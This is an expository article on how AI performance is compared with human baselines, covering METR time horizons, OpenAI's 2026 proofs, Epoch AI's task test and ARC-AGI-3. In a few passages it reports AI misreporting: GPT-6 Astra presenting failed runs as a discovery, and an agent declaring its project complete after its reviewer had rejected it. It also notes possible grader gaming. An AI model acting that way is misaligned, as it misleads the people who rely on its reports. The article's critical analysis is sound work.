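Researchers often say little about the people they compare machines with. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 tests for models that work with images, and only 49 reported a human baseline. Of those, one stated how long people had to answer, and one stated the resolution of their screens.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, says developers should disclose how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, which resources they could use, and how their test differed from the machine's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that people and machines should answer the same individual questions, and that researchers need enough participants who are new to the task.

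These details can greatly change a headline number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for such gaps. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so the trend is more trustworthy than the horizon lengths themselves. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility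 that remains untested.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Scores also depend on people's motivation. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* used a different kind of horizon, based on where the model's results and people's intersect. Its author later conceded that METR's testers lacked strong incentives. If better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 35.9 minutes. The author's forecast of when models would reach human level changed much less, from early to late 2026.

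### Time, attempts and cost

Which side scores higher can depend on the time limit. In 2024, METR's RE-Bench gave AI agents and human experts the same AI research tasks. The agents scored higher when each side had 2 hours, but the human experts scored higher when each had 32. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) notes that the best way to divide the hours into separate attempts also depended on the agent.

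Agents have since become much better at long tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an account of METR's November 2026 update, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A score can understate an agent's ability when the time limit is short. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write practice tasks that must be neither too easy nor too hard for other models. One agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when its limit went from 45 minutes to three hours, mainly because it had time to test its drafts on the other model and revise them. More time doesn't help every agent equally. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each gained only about 11 points between the shortest limit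 and the longest, while Claude models gained more. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents' gains typically leveled off after about nine hours.

Some agents don't use all the time they have. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long runs in which the agents spent less than half of their budget for model use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again.

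It isn't obvious whether stopping early is a failure of competence or performance. Another test, PostTrainBench, told GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. That is a fair way to measure how well a model can do the work, but knowing when to keep going is also an ability, one that most employers expect people to have.

The number of attempts affects the score. If an agent succeeds in 30 percent of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. This helps when something can pick out the success, such as a program that checks proofs. Otherwise somebody has to read all ten answers. A person who had one attempt has not taken the same test as an agent that had ten. Ten attempts also cost ten times as much as one, so a fair comparison should include what each side cost. The harness matters too. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, one model's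 score depended heavily on which of two harnesses it used.

### Scores that flatter machines

A model can also get a high score without having the ability being tested. Its training data may include the test questions, which is known as contamination. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* gives the example of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child must say where a girl will look for an object that somebody moved while she was away. The test is famous, so models' training data probably contains it many times, along with the answer.

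New questions would fix the contamination, but the test might still lack construct validity, meaning it might not measure the ability it is named after. Recognizing false beliefs is only one part of understanding other minds. One review found 220 tasks and measures that psychologists had used to assess this understanding.

Flawed official answers can also produce a difference in scores. The same team took 30 questions from each of nine tests of social and common-sense judgment and gave them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7 percent of the time. When they had to judge whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. For example, they gave "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but the official answer was "unsupportive". A model that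 scored 95 percent on this test would seem better than people at recognizing support, when it had instead learned to match the judgments of whoever wrote the test.

Graders can make mistakes too. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a study that gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum, where doctors had already answered them. Raters found 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22 percent of the doctors'. Collins objects that the human standard was low. Fluent writing may also have helped ChatGPT, since a courteous, well-organized answer can seem better than a hurried one even if its advice is no more accurate. To test this, researchers would have to grade accuracy separately from style.

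Automatic grading avoids that problem but can be too lenient. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a popular test's automatic checks.

### Centaur and the same answers by other means

Even when a test is fair and a computer system's answers match people's, the two may reach those answers by different methods. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present Centaur, a model built to match people's answers. They made it by further training Meta's language model Llama on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

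The team kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and had Centaur predict their choices. The score for each choice was −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, so lower scores are better. Guessing evenly between two options gives ln 2, or about 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 0.58 for the original Llama. Centaur therefore typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64 percent, while the others gave it about 57 and 56 percent.

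In one experimental game, players choose between two rockets, each of which usually flies to a particular planet. There they choose between two aliens, who may give them treasure. Centaur had trained on this game, and it still predicted people's choices well when magic carpets replaced the rockets. Its internal activity also predicted human brain activity better after the extra training.

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, replies that it leads toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the underlying mistake the "ascription fallacy", which is to assume that when a machine gives human answers, the theory that explains the human answers also explains the machine's.

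Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that human-like answers are easy to get, but their experiment doesn't show that an ordinary model can do what Centaur does. They gave five general-purpose models notes on the treasure game, without training them on people's choices. The best model scored 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). However, the notes included which aliens would pay out on the current turn. When the team removed this information, two of the models scored 0.67 and 0.69, which is close to guessing.

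Their brain experiment has a similar weakness. Models made up activity levels for 14 brain regions, and these correlated with human recordings at up to 0.93. However, the team acknowledges that the models may have copied a sample pattern included in the instructions. At most, the experiment shows that a high correlation with brain data can be easy to produce.

Their argument from Centaur's design is better. According to standard theories, people playing the game adjust their expectations after each reward and can keep only three or four things in mind. By contrast, Centaur's internal settings don't change during a game, and it can use the record of every earlier turn. The team also says Centaur doesn't plan by working out where each rocket is likely to go, but they infer this from its general design without looking inside it to check.

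Centaur also behaves less like a person when it plays a whole game itself than when it predicts someone's next move from their real record, which is easier. Binz and colleagues found that it earned about as much as people in one exploration game and explored in a similar way. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that it failed to reproduce how people change their choices when they have more turns left.

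Some critics suspected that models like Centaur only continue the pattern of a person's earlier choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested this by training 14 smaller models on Centaur's training data and hiding parts of the transcripts from them. Without the instructions, eight of these models kept 84 percent of their advantage over guessing. Without the instructions, what people had seen, or the feedback they had received, the models' predictions became worse than guessing, so the models had been using the content of the experiments.

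Even so, Oh and Gobet deny that such models are theories of cognition, because the models specify no mechanism. They recommend using the models to estimate how predictable people's choices are, and therefore how much a real theory still has to explain.

Millière and Rathkopf warn against the opposite mistake, "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a competence because it works differently from ours. A program with a general method for addition can add, whether or not people do it the same way, but a program that has only memorized a list of sums can't, because it will fail on any sum not on the list.

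### A test for headlines

Anyone who reads that AI has beaten people at something, or failed at something a child can do, can ask:

1. Which people took part, how many were there, and did they have a good reason to try?
2. Did both sides get the same preparation, tools, time and number of attempts, and what did each side cost?
3. Could the model have seen the questions or their answers in training?
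4. Who decided which answers were right, and would competent people agree with them?
5. If the machine failed, does it still fail with a few examples or a different answer format? If it succeeded, does it still succeed on new questions of the same kind?
6. If the headline is about how the machine thinks, is there any evidence besides matching scores?

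## Technical work: checkable problems and open-ended projects

Some of the hardest technical problems have solutions that are easy to check. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a computer can check a formal proof step by step. The best computer systems now do better than nearly everyone on such problems. But working engineers and scientists also decide what is worth trying, notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and write up the result so that a colleague can use it. Systems that win contests do this work much less well, and nobody has a reliable automatic way to grade it.

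### Contests and open problems

At the 2025 ICPC, the top programming contest for universities, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, 2025). AI systems have also improved quickly at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points in 2024, after experts had translated the problems into a formal language and computers had worked on them for days. A year later, Gemini Deep Think worked from the ordinary wording and scored 35 within the contestants' time limit. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had earned full marks, according to AFP. NDTV counted seven perfect scores among the 666 human contestants.

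Contest problems have known solutions, and organizers choose ones that a talented student can solve in a few hours. Open research problems come with no such guarantee. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had begun training the model only on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

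Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In those cases the model found the argument with little human help beyond the question. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The count of 372 leaves out any problems the model tried and failed to solve, so it is not a success rate. OpenAI published separate statistics on its attempts.

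### The Unique Games Conjecture

The best known of the October results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of k colors and each constraint links two variables so that the color of one determines the color of the other.

With three colors numbered 0, 1 and 2, a constraint might be y = x + 1, where 2 + 1 counts as 0. The constraints y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 1 can all hold, for example when x is 0, y is 1 and z is 2. If the last constraint becomes x = z + 2, no coloring satisfies all three, although it is easy to satisfy two.

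When all the constraints in a puzzle can hold together, you can easily find the coloring by trying each color for one variable and following the constraints to all the others. When only 99 percent can hold, this method breaks down, because a single bad constraint gives the wrong color to everything after it in the chain. Khot conjectured that, given enough colors, it is NP-hard even to distinguish a puzzle in which 99 percent of the constraints can hold from one in which at most 1 percent can, and that this remains true however close the two figures are to 100 and 0. "NP-hard" means that an efficient method for this problem would also solve thousands of others for which hardly anyone expects an efficient method to exist.

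The conjecture matters because people often settle for approximate answers. Suppose a host wants to split guests between two rooms so as to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. An algorithm from 1995 always separates at least about 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best possible split. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and has the same consequence for a whole family of optimization problems.

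Proofs in this area usually need a code, which records a choice of color in a long table that someone can check by reading just a few entries. The classic one is the long code. For three colors, it uses the eight strings from 000 to 111, in order. It records the first color as the first digit of each string, the second color as the second digit, and the third color as the third digit. The second color is therefore recorded as 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

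A checker can then run a noise test, which picks a string at random, flips each of its digits with a small probability, and compares the table's entries for the original and altered strings. If the chance of a flip is 1 percent, the two entries in a proper table differ 1 percent of the time. In a table filled in by majority vote over many colors, where each entry depends a little on every color, they differ about 6 percent of the time. The checker can therefore collect evidence that a table records a single color by reading only two entries per test.

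The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof of the conjecture for years. In messages that Aaronson, her husband, published the next day, she wrote that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The construction is recursive, and she said it is neither the long code nor its more compact variant, the short code. She also noted that the paper proves the hardness of the main applications without relying on the conjecture.

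### What the computer checked

The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean checks that every step follows logically from earlier ones, so readers can know that the formal theorem is true without trusting the model or even understanding the argument.

Even the most checkable task includes a small open-ended one, because people still have to confirm that the formal theorem is the one they wanted. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Johan Commelin, who directs a library of formal proofs, says that this requires human experts to read the Lean code. He adds that some of the October formalizations appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers claimed. In November, five physicists and mathematicians checked another of OpenAI's proofs, on the quantum theory of the strong nuclear force. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills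 Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe their main job as making sure that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. The committee accepted the result later that month.

Lean covered about 42 percent of the October papers in the first days. Without it, errors could get through. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch says the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

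### Did the model only recombine what it had read?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed earlier AI solutions as mostly fast recombination of existing techniques. Their claim could mean that each step resembles something already in print, which is also true of most human mathematics. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) jokes that AI is "merely combining known ideas", unlike most mathematicians. The claim is more interesting if it means that models can't come up with a central idea that the literature lacks.

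The result that first drew wide attention fits the recombination story fairly well. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, the key ideas came from algebraic number theory, a distant field. Quanta Magazine called the proof innovative but noted that human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

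The Unique Games proof is much harder to explain this way, because an expert who knew the existing codes well did not recognize the one at its center. She judged it after one evening with a paper she found nearly unreadable, and someone may still find an earlier code that it builds on. She also suspects that a more natural proof exists. But neither finding would show that the model had read this construction.

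In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation, given a suitable oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers yes-or-no questions. Aaronson writes that most specialists expected the answer to be no, but the model proved that it is yes.

Other proofs confirmed what people already believed. In November an AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Roughly, it states that a simple enough formula whose value depends on many yes-or-no variables must depend substantially on at least one of them. Knowing the likely answer had not made the proof easy. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a 2019 attempt that turned out to be wrong.

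### What the machine did alone

The Unique Games result allows an unusually good comparison with human work. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026), friends messaged Dor Minzer of MIT on September 11 about rumors that OpenAI had a proof. Minzer had spent seven years on related questions and had recently proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, with two graduate students. They posted a 95-page paper on September 14. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that they also used a new code, and that OpenAI's result is stronger.

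The rumors were circulating before the preprint appeared, which suggests that the model had not simply built on it, although the manuscript OpenAI released is dated September 23, after the preprint. The model may well have relied on decades of published work on the problem, including Minzer's, as Minzer's students did.

It is less clear what the machine did alone on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a famous problem about them in 88 hours. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) covers the announcement and the human research behind the result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work, Live Science reported that month. OpenAI denied having seen the work. If Buckmaster is right, people had already found the promising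 approach, and the agents carried it through to a solution. That would still be impressive, but choosing an approach is a large part of a research mathematician's work.

### Correct but hard to read

Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She complained of irrelevant citations and had to ask GPT-6 Astra to assemble one of the central claims from scattered pieces. Chaim Goodman-Strauss, quoted in Quanta Magazine, found new ideas in a paper on a three-dimensional tile that never repeats its pattern, but found the paper "unnecessarily difficult to read". Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, couldn't point to a specific flaw in several papers in his field because they were too vague to count as proofs.

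OpenAI's model produced papers that were excellent in the parts a computer can check but poor in the rest. A mathematician who wrote this badly would have trouble persuading anyone to read the proof. According to Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games paper and got one. OpenAI's model may have been able to write clearly too.

### Time horizons

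METR calculates its time horizons by plotting an agent's successes and failures against the logarithm of the time skilled people need for each task, then fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 toward 0. The formula comes to:

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b controls how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent whatever b is, so h is the time horizon.

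Take a horizon of 40 hours, about the working week that METR's November 2026 update gave for models such as GPT-6 Astra. Margondai and colleagues report that the horizon for 80 percent reliability is roughly a quarter of the usual one, which corresponds to b = 1. The curve then gives:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 99% |
| 3 hours | 93% |
| 10 hours | 80% |
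| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours | 20% |

A "one-week" agent can't be left to work alone for a week the way an employee can. If the job requires 99 percent reliability, the same agent is suitable only for tasks of less than half an hour.

Horizons have grown at an accelerating rate. Margondai and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold growth per year. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold per year.

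The extremes of the curve are uncertain. Toby Ord showed in 2025 that METR's data also fit a model in which an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of work. On that model, the chance of success on the 160-hour task would be about 6 percent instead of 20. Few very long tasks have measured human times, so nobody can be very confident which curve is right for them.

A bigger limitation is the choice of tasks, which come mostly from software and research engineering and have a clear goal and a way to score the result. The horizon is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent copes with an assignment from a busy colleague who has left much of it unstated.

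### Research tasks and code at work

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without further help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March.

The curve for a 40-hour horizon predicts about 93 percent success on a three-hour task. A 46 percent success rate at three hours implies a horizon of about two and a half hours, roughly one-fifteenth of METR's. The comparison is rough because the agents may not have been the same, the human times are estimates, and researchers choose which tasks to hand over. Still, estimation error alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large. Tasks inside a company depend on its particular code and habits, and someone has to decide whether the result is good enough to use.

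Programming shows a similar gap. METR found that maintainers, the people in charge of a software project, often reject AI-written changes that pass automatic checks. Maintainers consider whether a change fits the rest of the project and whether the next programmer will understand it, and a simple pass mark doesn't measure either. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change on whether the project would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1 percent. Maintainers also reject plenty of human contributions, so this score would mean more alongside a figure for experienced programmers.

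Skill at one checkable subject doesn't guarantee skill at another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's combined index for mathematics but scored 164 on the one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the models' work on each task using a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

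*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65 percent. In one of its failures, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these missing answers as an important discovery about what the models could do. Each step could have passed an automatic check, since the code ran and the percentages were correct, but a competent researcher would have been suspicious of the missing answers.

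Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a graphic with too much information, whereas an Epoch designer drew a simple chart. But Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task drawn from Epoch's work. In research, they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

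A model can average 82 percent without completing any task because a finished job needs every part to be right. If a model had an independent 82 percent chance of meeting each of ten rubric items, it would meet all ten only 14 percent of the time. At 65 percent, it would do so about once in 74 attempts. Real items are not independent, but the calculation shows why someone may still need to check everything a very helpful model produces.

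The test is small, and its standard comes from one research group with strong preferences about how its work should look. Many capable outsiders would also miss some of those preferences. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center, so the employee standard is not the only reasonable one. The models' failure to notice flaws in their own work is more serious than missing those preferences, because it would cause trouble for any employer.

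### Professional and freelance work

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers a much wider range of jobs. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each task calls for something a professional might deliver, such as a report. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks and compared the results without knowing which came from a person. Margondai and colleagues report that in the 2025 results, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the tasks. That was roughly three times the rate of the previous year's models, so the figure is probably well out of date. The graders agreed with one another only to a limited extent.

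In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose a test's occupations by their share of the economy. Their test has 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly in software engineering. Their approach is better for tracking the strongest models, but GDPval's broader selection of occupations is more useful for comparing machines with the working population.

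The Remote Labor Index produced a very different figure in the same year. It uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields and measures how many an agent can complete to a professional standard. According to a reader commenting on Hong and colleagues, the best agent completed 2.5 percent in 2025 and GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent. Poor quality accounted for 45.6 percent of the failures, and another 35.7 percent involved incomplete or malformed work.

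The scores of nearly half on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the freelance projects are compatible because the tests set different standards. A GDPval task ends in one deliverable, and a grader can prefer the model's version without thinking it flawless, while a freelance client needs the whole project, in files that open. These agents are also more than a year old, and METR's horizons have grown about tenfold since then, so agents may no longer fail 97 percent of such projects.

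People don't always outperform AI where quality is a matter of judgment. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, describes a legal research comparison in which lawyers with digital search tools had a median score of 69 percent, ChatGPT scored 74 percent and specialized programs scored up to 78 percent. In another study, beauty product advertisements that AI had created on its own drew 19 percent more clicks than the alternative, although people who knew an advertisement was AI-generated were almost a third less likely to buy. Because these assignments were short and had clear briefs, the results suggest that models struggle more with unstated goals and long chains of decisions than with taste.

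### Training on answers a computer can mark

The leading explanation for the gap is that training works best where a computer can mark the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If two of eight attempts at a proof pass, the average mark is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each success then gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the model shifts toward whatever the two successes did differently. Developers can repeat this on a huge number of problems without needing people to judge the answers.

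No automatic test can show whether a research plan is good. Developers can pay experts to judge it, which is slow, or use another model as the judge, but then the first model may learn to score well instead of planning well. Automatic checking also helps after training, because an agent can discard proofs that fail and try again, but it gets no such signal when it writes a misleading report.

This mechanism explains why the same papers could contain correct proofs and very poor prose. It also fits Hong and colleagues' finding that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that involved judgment. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in November of a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work. Researchers disagree about whether more training with current methods would close this gap. Kahn reports that in late 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder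 of OpenAI, and David Luan of Amazon doubted that these methods produce models that truly generalize, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI expected that scaling them up could still lead to AGI.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit the idea that AI systems do best on work that is easy to check. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. That code is fairly easy to test, whereas monitoring a run means judging whether something looks wrong. If ease of checking were all that mattered, agents should probably have done better on the code. Fable 5.2's 17-point lead on Epoch's tasks also counts against the view that present training can't improve performance on open-ended work, since Anthropic evidently found some way to do so.

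Models may do worse on open-ended projects than on checkable problems because of length and missing context, rather than because open-ended work is hard to mark. Open-ended projects tend to take longer than contest problems, and an agent usually knows less about an organization than its employees do. To separate these causes, researchers could pair checkable and open-ended tasks that take people equally long, and give agents and people the same background documents. If the gap disappeared, the difficulty of marking would not explain it.

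A more direct experiment would train a copy of a model further on only automatically marked mathematics and code. Experts would then compare the copy with the original on research planning and editing, without knowing which was which. If the mechanism is correct, the copy should improve a lot on new mathematics and code problems but only a little on planning and editing. Equal improvement on planning and editing would show that the mechanism is wrong.

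## Learning something new: unfamiliar problems, few examples and lasting memory

Training a language model for technical work can involve millions of practice problems, far more than any student sees. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, rather than how skilled it is. The amount of practice is therefore central to measuring intelligence, along with what the system knew at the start and how far the tasks are from anything it practiced on.

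Suppose two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 500 games and the other after 50,000. By Chollet's definition, the first person learned more intelligently, unless that person already knew a similar game. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was strong evidence of skill at Go but much weaker evidence of intelligence, because it came after so much practice.

### Puzzles with a few examples

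Along with the definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and each has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

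Computers did poorly on the ARC puzzles for years. The program that won the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of them by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 made the first real progress. These models work through a problem at length before answering. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2. People take about 300 seconds on each of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds on the earlier ones.

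High scores on these puzzles may be due in large part to practice. The foundation's paper on its next test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct colors for ARC puzzles, but neither the name ARC nor the color code was in the prompt.

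### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning, and apply what they learn to harder levels. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

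The score depends on how many actions a machine needs compared with people. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the machine takes a actions, its score for the level is

score = (h / a)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 scores 100 percent, one that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 50 scores 4 percent. Official runs stop a model at five times the human baseline, so a model that needs more actions than that scores zero. The paper's example, in which a model takes 100 actions and earns 1 percent, therefore could not occur on the official leaderboard.

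A cap limits the reward for beating the baseline, so that a lucky shortcut on one level can't hide failures on others. The paper's text sets the cap at 115 percent per level, but its formula caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a player who completes only the first four can earn at most 10/15, or 67 percent. No game can score above 100 percent.

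Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much experience of the game a player needs, but not how long they think or what the thinking costs.

### What people scored

ARC Prize (2026) launched the games with the slogan "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," which made it sound as if an ordinary person would get everything right.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco, though the technical paper gives 486. Participants earned about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and had one attempt at each game. The 100 percent figure means that each game was finished by at least two people.

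The foundation also published the results for each of the 25 public games. They add up to 342 attempts, of which 145 (42 percent) succeeded. All ten people who tried the game labeled r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

These figures are compatible because a game counts as solvable even if most people fail it. If every game had a success rate of 42 percent, a group of ten players would include at least two winners about 96 percent of the time. The designers tested 414 candidates to get their 135 games, and they revised or dropped games that too few people could finish. The 100 percent was therefore a condition for including a game rather than a discovery about people. It is still impressive that ordinary adults could finish so many unfamiliar games with no instructions, usually in under ten minutes.

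A fairer human score would be the testers' average, calculated on the same scale as the machines' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but 48 percent is plausible because players who finish only some levels get partial credit. The private games, which determine the official scores, are harder for people as well as machines, so an average person would probably score lower on those.

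### From under 1 percent to 100

In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The table gives later results on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test leading models. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it chooses. A provider's harness adds memory features that the company built for its own model.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
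|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz's November review of Fable 5.2 reported its score as 79 percent.

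ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, so this result is stronger than it may seem. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games the models won, and admits it was wrong. Once a leading model has inferred how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person.

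Astra did this partly by inventing a shorthand. In one game, it wrote a plan in its notes as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning changes to the lengths of colored mechanisms. When the foundation also let it run code, Astra built small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for fighting and another for predicting where the patrols would go.

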